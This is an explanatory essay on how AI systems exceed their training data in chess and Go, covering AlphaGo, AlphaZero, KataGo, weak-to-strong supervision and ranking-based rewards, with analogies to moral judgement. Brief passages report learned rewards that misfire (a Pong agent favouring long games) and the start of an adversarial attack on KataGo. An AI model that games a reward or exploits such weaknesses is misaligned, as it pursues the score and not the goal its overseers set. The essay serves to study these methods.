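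Skill selection can work even without a low temperature, because it breaks the assumption that every teacher is equally likely to have supplied each example. Suppose one chess player scores 0.6 in endgames and 0.3 in openings, and another does the reverse. If the two kinds of position are equally common, each player averages 0.45, and so does a model that learns from equal numbers of their moves in each. But if 90 per cent of the endgame moves come from the endgame player and 90 per cent of the opening moves from the other, a model that samples from the mixture scores 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.57. Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two experts, this gain requires the expert who is better on a given input to be, on average, more likely to have supplied it.

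Ordinary chess games probably meet this condition only weakly. Players choose openings they have studied, but in the middlegame a player who has no idea what to do still has to move, and that move goes into the record like anyone else's.

The remaining way, skill generalization, comes closer to producing new knowledge. The team asked questions that required two facts known to different experts, so no single expert could have answered them. A larger language model got 34 per cent right, compared with 20 per cent for a simple guessing rule. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it got over 60 per cent right. So a copy can combine facts that its teachers knew separately, as well as remove their errors. But each fact still came from somebody in the data, and the team says its framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

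### Asking for a rating nobody has

A model that takes a rating as an input might also beat the players in its data if users ask it for a higher rating than any of them had. Decision Transformer, a similar network from reinforcement learning, takes a desired score as an input, and users can ask it for a better result than any in its training data. Zhang and colleagues call this a promising direction for further research.

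Maia-3 would accept a rating higher than any human's, because its rating input goes up to 5000 and the strongest human players are rated around 3000. For a rating of 3500, it would mix 30 per cent of the list of numbers that represents a rating of 0 with 70 per cent of the list for 5000. Maia-2 doesn't allow this, because it puts everyone rated 2000 or more into a single category.

Raising the rating input has a regular effect within the range of the data, but nobody appears to have published a test of playing strength at a rating above that range. Each time Litman raised Maia-3's rating input by 100 points, the computation behind forks, the double attacks he studied, shifted towards the later layers of the network. He stopped at 2500, which is inside Maia-3's training range, and the Allie team also went no higher than 2500 in its tests of the top choice.

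The existing results give little reason to expect much from asking a model to play at a rating of 3500. Training never scored Maia-3's predictions at that rating, so the data do not determine what the network does there. Allie fell short even of 2500 when asked for it. *ChessGPT* (2023) reports that a language model trained on chess games and chess writing used the ratings in its prompts less than its developers wanted. Asking for a rating can only bring out differences in play that the network has learned to connect with such requests.

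A model that imitates weak players can contain much more chess knowledge than its moves show. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating setting and plays the best move at higher ones. They trained simple classifiers to read 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96 per cent accurate on average, with little difference between rating settings. The team then retrained only the network's last layer, using the best moves as targets. On held-out positions, this raised the share of best moves at settings below 1200 from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent.

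That is a much larger improvement than low temperature gives, but it relied on an engine to identify the best moves, and on positions where Maia-2 already found those moves when asked to play like a stronger human. Even with the new last layer, the lowest settings stayed a little below the 89.4 per cent that the original network reached at settings from 1800 to 1999, so the experiment doesn't show how to surpass the strongest players in the data.

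### Pooling moral verdicts

The same arithmetic applies to a model that learns from recorded moral verdicts and always gives the most common one. Suppose that some verdicts are right, and that 40 per cent of people judge a case correctly while the rest are spread across several wrong verdicts, some because they misread the story and others because they were tired or favoured a friend. The most common verdict is then the right one, and the model judges this case better than most of the people it learned from. But if 65 per cent of them share a prejudice, the model gives the prejudiced verdict every time, and the views of the other 35 per cent never appear in its answers. The recorded verdicts alone don't show whether the most common one is right or a shared error.

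## Human games combined with who won

A model that copies human moves can avoid the players' scattered mistakes, but it stays near their level. It can exceed that level when training also includes information about which moves are good. This information can be the results of millions of games, an engine's evaluations, the correct answers to some puzzles, or only a ranking of a dozen recordings. With less of it, the model's strength depends more on what the network already knows and on assumptions about what counts as better.

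### AlphaGo, stage by stage

Silver and colleagues began AlphaGo's training by teaching a 13-layer policy network to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from the KGS Go Server, where people play online. On new positions it predicted the human move 57.0 per cent of the time, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best result from any other research group. The simpler policy that AlphaGo used to play games to the end predicted only 24.2 per cent of moves, but it chose a move in 2 microseconds, while the network took 3 milliseconds.

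At this stage, the only information about the quality of moves came from the choice of players. The team used experts' moves, and Go servers rank players by their results.

The reinforcement stage started from an exact copy of the policy network trained on human moves. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, which stopped it from learning tricks that worked only against the latest one. After this training, it won more than 80 per cent of its games against the original network, a gap of more than 240 Elo points. Without any search, it also won 85 per cent of games against Pachi, an open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11 per cent against Pachi.

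Part of the gain may resemble the effect of a low temperature, because the network sampled its moves and training on results probably concentrated its probability on the moves it already favoured. Silver and colleagues don't separate this effect from improvement in which moves the network favoured. Training on results can also make the network prefer a good move that most players overlook, which a low temperature can't do, provided the network plays the move often enough for its wins to affect training.

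The value network was harder to train. When the team trained it to predict who won from positions in the KGS games, the average squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones, because the network had memorised the results of particular games. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so the network could predict the winner by recognising the game. At about 150 moves per game, 30 million positions contain only about 200,000 results.

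The team then had the reinforcement-trained network play itself and took 30 million positions, each from a different game. A network trained to predict the winner from these positions had an error of 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so it had memorised very little. A single evaluation came close to the accuracy of playing out many games with the strong policy, using 15,000 times less computation. The human games also recorded who won, but they provided too few independent examples. Because the rules of Go determine the winner of every finished game, the program could generate as many more examples as computing time allowed.

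The network that copied human moves worked better in the search than the stronger network trained on results. The team suggested that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. This could matter because the search gives each move a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has visited it. Suppose the human copy gives two moves probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, the stronger network gives them 0.97 and 0.01, and the two moves have equal evaluations so far. With the human copy, the search tries the second move after one visit to the first, because 0.4/2 is less than 0.3. With the stronger network, it first visits the first move 97 times. If the second move is better, the program may discover this too late.

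The value network, by contrast, worked better when trained on games played by the stronger policy than on games played by the policy that imitated humans. The finished program therefore used a network trained on human games to suggest moves and one trained on game results to choose between them.

AlphaGo Master, the version that won all 60 of its games against top professionals, also used human games and hand-designed features. In DeepMind's internal tournament, Silver and colleagues gave it an Elo rating of 4,858, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, later beat Master by 89 games to 11. Human data may have held Master back, though only at a level no human has reached, and other differences between the programs could also explain the result.

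### Learning from an engine's evaluations

A network can also learn from a strong judge instead of from results. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) took 10 million games between people on Lichess and kept only the positions. Stockfish 16 then spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position, estimating the player's chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would take about 24 years to run one at a time.

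The largest transformer had 270 million weights. Given a position and a move, it learned to predict which of 128 equal intervals between 0 and 100 per cent contained Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning. To play, it evaluated every legal move and picked the one with the highest expected chance of winning, without looking further ahead.

The student model reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people. Against other programs on the site, it was rated 2299, while its teacher, Stockfish, was rated 2713 with the time limit it had for labelling. That gap in Elo means the student would score about 8 per cent of the points against Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues write that their method needs a strong player to begin with and is unlikely to do much better than that player.

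The rating against people needs some caution because the program did not always play the network's own move. When the network gave each of its top five moves more than a 99 per cent chance of winning, the program played Stockfish's choice, because otherwise it sometimes drifted in won positions. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid calling any network that plays without search a grandmaster, because the evidence comes from online blitz and games between programs. The only other evidence they know of is five games against a person rated above 2100. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a Leela network won all five.

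Stockfish's evaluations come partly from search, which can reach checkmates, and partly from a network that learned from an earlier Stockfish built on human chess heuristics, so Stockfish isn't a verifier in the strict sense. But its evaluations don't depend on the judgement of the people whose games supplied the positions, so the student model could become far stronger than those people.

The kind of label also mattered. A version with 9 million weights solved 83.3 per cent of test puzzles when trained on Stockfish's evaluation of every move, but only 65.7 per cent when trained to copy its best move. Ruoss and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the amount of data, since each position has one best move but about thirty moves to evaluate. Evaluations also show how bad the bad moves are, which a record of chosen moves does not.

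Training on engine labels helps less in positions unlike those in the training data. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer of the same size to copy Stockfish's best moves. They left out positions that can arise only after a pawn promotion, such as those with three white queens. In positions with extra pieces, 97 per cent of the network's moves were legal, but only 30 per cent matched Stockfish's choice, compared with 56 per cent in ordinary positions.

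The same network played a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It finished third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions. It came last in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king. An engine that searches can work out its move in an unfamiliar position, while the network has to rely on what it learned from other positions.

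Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for a similar weakness inside the network that Ruoss and colleagues had trained. They built simple classifiers to detect, from the network's internal activity, six strategic concepts such as a well-placed knight. The most accurate kind of classifier did 4 to 11 percentage points worse on Chess960 positions than on standard ones. The Chess960 set had only 240 positions, and some of the drop may come from the classifiers themselves.

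Game results can still improve a network that has already learned from a search. Miłosz and colleagues started with a Leela network trained to predict how often Leela's search visited each move. They had it play itself without search and rewarded it for results. After about 2,000 training steps, its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent, while its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. Without any restraint, this training led the network to play only a single line, so the team penalised it for abandoning moves that the original version had rated as promising. The penalty preserved the kind of variety that had made the network trained to imitate human moves useful in AlphaGo's search.

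In a control experiment, the team trained the network on puzzles alone. The network made the largest tactical gains in the study but lost roughly 260 Elo points. Puzzles have checkable answers, but they cover only positions where one move stands out, and most positions in a chess game have no such move. A model of moral judgement trained only on questions with checkable answers, such as what an action will cause, could likewise improve on those questions and get worse on the rest.

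### Learning from a weaker teacher

In the experiments described so far, the source of the labels was at least as strong as the student. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied the reverse in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, because people may have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They used small language models in place of human supervisors.

For chess, they trained a small model on the correct first moves of Lichess puzzles and had it answer other puzzles. They then trained a larger model on those answers, including the wrong ones, and trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers for comparison. They measured the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

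(student − teacher) / (model trained on correct answers − teacher).

If the teacher solves 20 per cent of puzzles, the student 36 per cent and the model trained on correct answers 60 per cent, the student has recovered 40 per cent of the gap (16 of 40 percentage points).

On the chess puzzles, students only a little larger than their teachers recovered more than 40 per cent of the performance gap in some cases. Students of the smallest teachers recovered almost nothing, and for a given teacher, larger students recovered a smaller share. When a weak model taught a slightly larger one, which then taught a larger one still, accuracy kept rising past the point where a single jump had stopped producing gains.

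The student outperformed its teacher because it had already been trained on a large body of text, and the weak labels mostly drew out chess ability it already had. Burns and colleagues warn that this may make their results look too good, since that text contained strong human performance, and a superhuman system may have abilities that no human text demonstrates. The students also copied some of their teachers' errors, agreeing with them more often than the teachers were right. The team notes that with unlimited data, a student that fitted the weak labels perfectly would do no better than its teacher.

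The team also tested the method on 22 sets of language questions, some of them about ethics. In the ethics sets, the answers counted as correct are human judgements. A student that recovered the whole gap on these sets would agree with those judgements as often as a model trained on them directly, but we couldn't tell from its score whether it had improved on them.

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict when a weak teacher was right, based on the teacher's internal activity. They trained it on puzzles with known solutions. The teacher found the best move in only 6.9 per cent of puzzles, but about 95 per cent of the answers that the network rated most likely to be correct were correct.

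They then trained Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion weights, on equal numbers of examples chosen in different ways. It solved 38.1 per cent of new puzzles after training on randomly selected answers from the teacher, 39.9 per cent after training on correct answers to randomly selected puzzles, and 44.1 per cent after training on the trusted answers. When a series of increasingly large models each taught the next, the last one solved 48.2 per cent.

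A weak teacher's answers can be better training material than correct ones. Most of the gain came from the choice of puzzles. When the team kept the trusted puzzles but replaced the teacher's answers with the recorded solutions, the model still reached 43.6 per cent. Some of the teacher's apparent errors were also good moves that Stockfish rated above the recorded solution. The method worked less well with another family of models, OLMo2, whose largest student reached 41.5 per cent with trusted answers and 54.5 per cent with correct ones.

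The small network needs correct answers to learn from, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method where there is no ground truth. It also did worse when they moved it to a different type of task. To use it for moral verdicts, someone would first have to decide which of the teacher's verdicts were right.

### Learning from a ranking

A ranking contains much less information than a set of correct answers. It shows only that one performance was better than another, not why or by how much. Even so, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, used rankings to train programs that outperformed the demonstrations they learned from, though in video games and simulated robotics, not chess or Go.

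Their method, T-REX, has two steps. A network first learns to give each moment of play a reward, so that better-ranked recordings have higher totals. If recordings i and j have totals Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the network's probability that j is the better one is

P = e^(Rⱼ) / (e^(Rᵢ) + e^(Rⱼ)),

which is the Elo curve in different units. With totals of 3 and 5, the probability that the second recording is better is 0.88. If the ranking agrees, the penalty is small, and if it doesn't, training pushes the totals the other way. In the second step, a new program learns by reinforcement to collect as much of this reward as it can, without access to the game's real score.

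For each of eight Atari games, the team recorded a partly trained program playing 12 times and ranked the recordings by their real scores, which gives 66 pairs of recordings per game. They hid the score display from the network, so it had to find other signs of good play. The copying program learned from the same recordings. The results below are the best of three training runs.

| Game | Best recording | Copying the recordings | T-REX |
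|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 568 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 8 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 150 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 0 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 88 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best recording in seven games, often by a wide margin, but the learned reward was still unreliable. In Pong it favoured long games over winning ones, and in Hero the program trained on it scored nothing. In Q*bert the reward tracked the real score poorly, but the program happened to find a repeatable way to score that never appeared in the recordings, by luring an enemy off the edge. Without the games' real scores, nobody could have told from the learned reward that the program had succeeded in Q*bert and failed in Hero.

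The team also tried rankings from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who read a short description of each game's goal and judged which of two recordings was better. Each pair received six judgements, and the team used the most common answer. Depending on the game, these answers agreed with the real scores for 63 to 88 per cent of pairs. T-REX still did better than the recorded player in five of the eight games.

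Of these experiments, this one is closest to moral judgement, because people can also say which of two actions is better without being able to say exactly why. The results are encouraging because the learned reward held up well even when many of the comparisons were wrong. But Brown and colleagues needed the game's score to measure how often the workers erred and to discover that three of the programs had failed to improve.

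For the simulated robots, the team also ranked recordings without judges, by when the learning program had made them, counting later ones as better. In most cases this worked about as well as ranking by real performance. The order still contained information from the real reward, because the program had improved by training on it.

A follow-up, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), removes that source too. The method copies the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of random behaviour to the copy, and assumes that the noisier versions are worse. This is a safe assumption in most games, because random play is usually terrible. But noise also makes the demonstrator's habitual mistakes less frequent, and the ranking treats that as a decline in quality. Applied to moral verdicts, the method could learn to reward a prejudice that most people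 share, because the prejudice would be strongest in the versions with the least noise.

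## Self-play without human games

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, engine evaluations or rankings. DeepMind gave it the rules, and its training data came entirely from games it played against itself. Training alternated between playing games with the current network and adjusting the network to fit what happened in those games.

### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero has a single network with two outputs: a list of move probabilities, p, and an estimate of who will win, v. The weights start at random, so the first games are nonsense. Silver and colleagues describe a cycle that runs like this:

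1. In each position, the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds, and counts how often the search visited each move.
2. For the first 30 moves of a game, it picks moves at random in proportion to those visits, which keeps the games varied. After that it plays the most visited move.
3. The game ends when both sides pass, when one side resigns, or after 722 moves. The rules determine the winner, and the program stores the result z with every position, as +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not.
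4. Training adjusts the network so that p moves towards the search's share of visits and v moves towards z.
5. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55 per cent, it takes over and generates the next games, 25,000 at a time.

The 55 per cent rule reduces the chance of promoting a network that won by luck. A new network only as strong as the old one would win about 200 of 400 games, with a standard deviation of 10, so it would win more than 220 only about one time in fifty.

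The search resembles AlphaGo's, except that it evaluates new positions by v alone, without playing games out to the end with a cruder policy. The program mixes random noise into the move probabilities at the root, with a weight of 25 per cent, so that the search sometimes tries moves to which the network gives low probability.

The training step minimises

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a) + c‖θ‖²,

where π(a) is the share of visits that move a received and the sum is over all moves. The last term adds up the squares of all the weights θ, multiplied by c = 0.0001. It discourages large weights, which makes it harder for the network to memorise individual games.

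The middle term is the penalty from imitation learning with a different target. When a network learns to copy people, π is 1 for the move the person played and 0 for every other move. In AlphaGo Zero, π instead holds the move probabilities from the network's own search, which usually plays much better than the network does alone.

### One update, worked through

Suppose a position has two reasonable moves, A and B. The network gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. After 1,600 simulations, the search has visited A 400 times and B 1,200 times, so the new targets are 0.25 and 0.75. The penalty on the move probabilities is

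−0.25 ln 0.7 − 0.75 ln 0.3 = 0.992.

The cross-entropy would reach its minimum, 0.562, if the network gave A exactly 0.25 and B exactly 0.75. Training therefore makes B more probable and A less, though each step is small because the network uses the same weights for every other position. In the next similar position, the search starts with a higher probability for B and uses more of its simulations to explore what happens after it.

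The full formula for the bonus gives a rough estimate of how much higher the search rated B than A. The bonus is a constant times P√T/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to it and T is the number of visits to all moves. With the constant set to 1, the bonus after 1,600 simulations is 0.7 × 40/401, or 0.070, for A and 0.3 × 40/1,201, or 0.010, for B. The search always takes the move with the higher sum of average evaluation and bonus, which keeps the two sums nearly equal, so B's average evaluation must be about 0.06 higher than A's. On a scale from −1 to +1, that is a difference of 3 percentage points in the chance of winning.

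If the two evaluations had been equal, the visits would have settled at about 1,120 for A and 480 for B. The target would then be 0.7 and 0.3, which the network already predicted, so the update would teach it nothing about these moves. The search can correct the network only where looking ahead finds a difference in evaluation. These evaluations come from the network's own v or from lines that reach the end of the game, and v is only as accurate as training on the results z has made it.

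Learning probably starts near the end of the game, where the result is already mostly visible on the board. Once the value estimate v is roughly right there, the search can steer towards good endings from a few moves earlier, and results from those earlier positions become informative too.

After 3 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, as human beginners do. By 19 hours it had learned the basics of judging which groups of stones can avoid capture, and by 70 hours it was playing balanced games with several fights at once. It rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, and later dropped some of them for previously unknown variations. It was late to understand ladders, chases that can run across the whole board, although people learn them in their first lessons.

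### The same network, trained on people

DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games from the KGS server. The loss was the same, except that the error in predicting the winner had a hundredth of the weight, to stop the network from memorising results. On new KGS games, the network predicted 60.4 per cent of moves, more than any earlier program.

Silver and colleagues then compared both kinds of network on professional games that neither had trained on.

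| Network | Professional moves matched | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games, 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-taught, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-taught, larger network, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The error is the average squared difference between v and z, divided by four so that it ranges from 0 to 1. A network that rated every game as even would score 0.25. The human-trained network's error was 0.043 lower than that, and the self-taught network's was 0.073 lower, even though the self-taught network had trained without any human games.

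In the manuscript, Silver and colleagues wrote that the human-trained network was better at predicting the outcome of professional games, which contradicts the table. In the version published in *Nature*, they wrote that it was better at predicting professional moves, which agrees with the table, so the manuscript's wording looks like a slip.

The human-trained player was stronger at first, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. Both used tree search when they played, so the difference came from what the networks had learned. The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves but ended up weaker, as the earlier discussion of blunders would suggest.

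The experiment changed several things at once, though. The human games came from amateurs, and a human record gives one target move per position, while a search gives a distribution over moves. The self-taught network also had many more games to learn from, 4.9 million by the end of the three days, compared with roughly 200,000 in the KGS data that AlphaGo had used. The result suggests that self-play as a whole worked better than copying human games, but it can't show how much of the difference came from the win signal.

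Gavin, a blogger, argued from these figures that professionals must play a suboptimal move at least half the time, because AlphaGo Zero is far stronger than any human and disagrees with them on about half of their moves. But a position can have several equally good moves, so a disagreement doesn't always mean that one side made a mistake. The larger self-taught network also played better than the smaller one and agreed with professionals slightly more often, so disagreement is a poor measure of error. Gavin himself doubted his argument because it treats the moves of a game as independent of each other.

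### The matches and the raw network

AlphaGo Zero became stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours, it won all 100 games against AlphaGo Lee under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match, with two hours per player. AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with 4 of Google's TPU chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee doesn't isolate the effect of training without human games, because the two programs also had different networks. Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same self-play games. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of network with the newer type added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the separate policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. Because the training games were the same, these gains came from the network design.

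For the final version, DeepMind doubled the depth of the network and trained it for 40 days on 29 million games. This version beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. In the internal tournament it was rated 5,185, 327 points above Master. The expected score for that gap is about 87 per cent, close to the match result.

The tournament also included AlphaGo Zero's raw network, which played its most probable move without looking ahead. It had learned enough from millions of searches in training to earn a rating of 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten a professional in 2015 by searching with 176 graphics chips.

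Search added another 2,130 Elo points. The Elo formula predicts that the raw network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, a rate too low to check by playing. Most of AlphaGo Zero's playing strength therefore depends on search. But the network and the search can't really be separated, because a search guided by a poor network would be weak, and the network became good by learning from searches.

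### AlphaZero in chess and shogi

AlphaZero applied the same method to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. The loss function stayed the same, with z = 0 for a draw. DeepMind removed the test against the previous best network, so the latest network always generated the games. It also stopped using rotations and reflections, which are valid in Go but not in chess, where pawns only move forward. The settings were nearly identical across the three games.

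According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish at chess after 4 hours of training and Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion, after less than 2. It then played 100 games of each against a leading program, with one minute per move.

| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 | 64% |
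| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | 91% |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, 3-day version | 60 | – | 40 | 60% |

AlphaZero didn't lose a game in the chess match against Stockfish, but its 64 per cent score corresponds to a lead of only about 100 Elo points. Strong chess programs draw most of their games, which narrows the differences between their scores. The hardware also differed, with AlphaZero on 4 TPUs and Stockfish on 64 processor threads, so the match compared whole systems.

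During training, AlphaZero also came up with the 12 most popular human openings, playing each of them frequently at some stage. The team then started 100 games against Stockfish from each opening. Over the 1,200 games, AlphaZero won 290, drew 886 and lost 24, a score of 61 per cent with draws counted as half. So its advantage did not depend on choosing the opening.

DeepMind's *AlphaZero shedding new light on chess shogi and go* gives training times of about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. DeepMind generated the games on 5,000 TPUs at once, so the computing done in 9 hours for chess would take years on one chip.

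### Open versions: Leela and KataGo

Open-source projects have reproduced the method. Leela Zero for Go and Leela Chess Zero (the Leela of the earlier sections) followed AlphaZero's design and spread the computation over many computers. Their success shows that the results don't depend on anything only DeepMind had, apart from the scale of its hardware.

KataGo greatly reduced the computation needed for self-play learning. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) put DeepMind's main AlphaZero run at about 41 TPU-years. KataGo started from random play and trained for a week on about 30 graphics processors. Wu estimated that it had reached the level of a strong professional, or perhaps slightly above the best humans, with about a fifth of the self-play computation Leela Zero needed. He cautioned that he hadn't tested the techniques in longer runs.

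One of Wu's improvements addresses how little information the win signal contains. Each move gives the network a full distribution of search visits to learn from, but the whole game gives it only one result, which is noisy because a player can win after many bad moves. Wu therefore had the network also predict the final score margin and who ends up owning each of the board's 361 points, both of which can be read from the finished board.

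Suppose the network gives a group of stones a 90 per cent chance of surviving, and the opponent captures it. For each point of the group, the ownership penalty is −ln 0.1, or 2.30, before weighting, compared with −ln 0.9, or 0.11, if the group had survived. If the network were trained only on the result, it would learn that it had lost a game it had predicted it would win, and it might need many such games to trace the loss to that group. Wu offers this explanation as intuition and says he has no formal evidence for it, but the extra targets made training considerably more efficient in his experiments.

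The extra targets give the network more information derived from the same rules that decide the winner, and they involve no human opinion about good play.

### One design, two sets of games

Chessformer, a network design, allows a comparison in chess like DeepMind's in Go. Monroe and colleagues trained it on human games to get Maia-3, which predicts 57.1 per cent of people's moves, and on Leela's self-play games to get Leela-CF, which plays to win.

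Leela-CF was trained entirely on games played by an earlier Leela network, because generating games takes by far the most computation in AlphaZero's method. The team took the games from an April 2024 Leela run and kept only those played after the program's strength had levelled off. In those games, the earlier network searched 600 positions per move. Leela-CF learned to predict the search's distribution of moves and the results of the games, so it imitates a superhuman player.

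In initial experiments, Chessformer networks reached almost the same strength whether an older type of network or another Chessformer had played the training games. The team concluded that the strength of the searching player that plays the training games matters much more than the kind of network it uses.

Without search, Leela-CF was rated 2374 when it played its most probable move and 2466 when it evaluated the position after every legal move and chose the move with the best evaluation. On the same scale, the strongest network of Ruoss and colleagues, which learned from Stockfish's evaluations, was rated 2299.

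With search, the Leela engine played over 100 Elo points stronger with Leela-CF than with a network of about the same size that it had previously used in tournaments. Stockfish gained about 46 points in the 14 months between versions 16 and 17. Versions of Leela with Chessformer networks won Cup 11 and Swiss tournaments 6 and 7 of the Top Chess Engine Championship. Stockfish competed in all three and lost the Cup 11 final to Leela. Monroe and colleagues still describe Stockfish as generally considered the strongest engine, and three tournament wins don't establish which engine is stronger.

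The comparison with Maia-3 is less controlled than DeepMind's. Leela-CF has 191 million weights and Maia-3 has 79 million, and Maia-3 also takes the players' ratings as input. The team did not report a match between them. But even a larger Maia-3 would be unlikely to challenge Stockfish, because it is trained only to play like people.

### What each ingredient contributes

AlphaGo Zero's training combined the win signal with search, a perfect simulator of the game and an opponent of its own strength. DeepMind's published comparisons vary the network and the source of the training games but don't remove these four components one at a time, so each one's contribution has to be inferred.

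Search made learning much more efficient, but a program can improve without it. AlphaGo's policy network became much stronger during reinforcement learning, when it trained on the results of games it played without search. Search adds a detailed training target for every move, whereas the result gives one number for the whole game.

AlphaGo Zero could use the rules of Go as a perfect simulator for its search, because they determine exactly which moves are legal and what the board looks like after each one. At about 150 moves per game, its 4.9 million training games involved more than a trillion simulations. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, instead searched with a model of the game that it had learned from play, and it matched AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi. The real rules still determined the result of each training game.

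Silver and colleagues scored AlphaGo Zero's training games under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which give a definite score for any final board. Human scoring rules in Go assume that players stop when the borders of their territory are settled, and a program that plays at random does not do that. For matches, the researchers used Chinese rules.

A player learns almost nothing from a lopsided game. The result of an even game carries one bit of information, but if one side wins 99 per cent of the time (a gap of about 800 Elo points), the result carries only 0.08 bits on average. A beginner who played only Lee Sedol would lose every game, and a value network trained on those games would learn to predict a loss from any position. Self-play avoids this because the opponent improves at the same rate as the player.

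The program's search, simulator and equal opponent lead to progress only because it also has a win signal. If nobody scored the games, either at the end or inside the search, the search would still produce a distribution of visits, and training would still move the network towards it. But the evaluations guiding the search would come from the network's random starting weights, and training would only make the network match them more closely.

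A model could reason at length about moral cases, or debate them with a copy of itself, and then train on its own conclusions. It would start from human judgements instead of random weights, so its conclusions might be sensible from the beginning. Longer reasoning could also remove inconsistencies and careless errors. But if its evaluations contained a prejudice, nothing in the training would expose it the way a lost game exposes a bad evaluation in chess or Go.

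## What makes winning a reliable test

A lost game can expose a bad evaluation because the rules determine the result, not the network that made the evaluation. This independence is one of six properties that make winning a good test of play.

1. The result doesn't depend on the player's opinion. A program may give itself a 99 per cent chance of winning one move before its opponent delivers checkmate, and it still loses.
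2. Every finished game has a result, however strange the game. The Tromp-Taylor rules for Go, for instance, give a player one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point in an area that touches only their stones, so even a board filled at random has a score.
3. Results are cheap. A person who took a minute to score each of AlphaGo Zero's 29 million games would have needed 55 years without a break.
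4. Nobody disputes the result. Players can argue for years about which move lost a famous game, but not about who lost it.
5. It is hard to win without playing well. Sounding confident doesn't help, and neither does playing moves that merely look like a strong player's.
6. Winning is what the skill is for. A learner can pass a written driving test and still drive badly, because the written test stands in for something else. Being good at chess just means being good at winning chess games.

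### One result for a whole game

The result scores a whole game rather than each move, so it is a noisy guide to which move was best. Suppose one move gives a 60 per cent chance of winning and another gives 55 per cent. A program that compared them by playing games from the position after each move and counting wins would need about 800 games per move before the expected difference was twice the standard error. This much noise is tolerable because a program can play games quickly and with little computation, but the same test would be nearly useless if each trial took a month.

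In chess, positions with few pieces can be checked exactly. An endgame tablebase records the true value of every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. Programmers fill it in backwards from checkmate, working out each position's value from the positions one move later. Any position that never turns out to be a win or a loss is a draw.

A tablebase can identify the exact move that turned a draw into a loss, which the result of the game doesn't reveal. But the tables for seven pieces take up many terabytes, and a game of chess starts with 32. Nothing similar exists for Go on a full-sized board.

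### Beating KataGo without playing well

The most directly tested of the six properties is the difficulty of winning without playing well. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, by looking for its weaknesses.

The team could run KataGo's network on any position but could not use its weights. Their attacker started from random weights and played against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not copy it. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The untrained attacker would almost always lose to KataGo at full strength, so the team began with an early version of KataGo. As the attacker's win rate rose, they moved to stronger versions and then gave KataGo more search.

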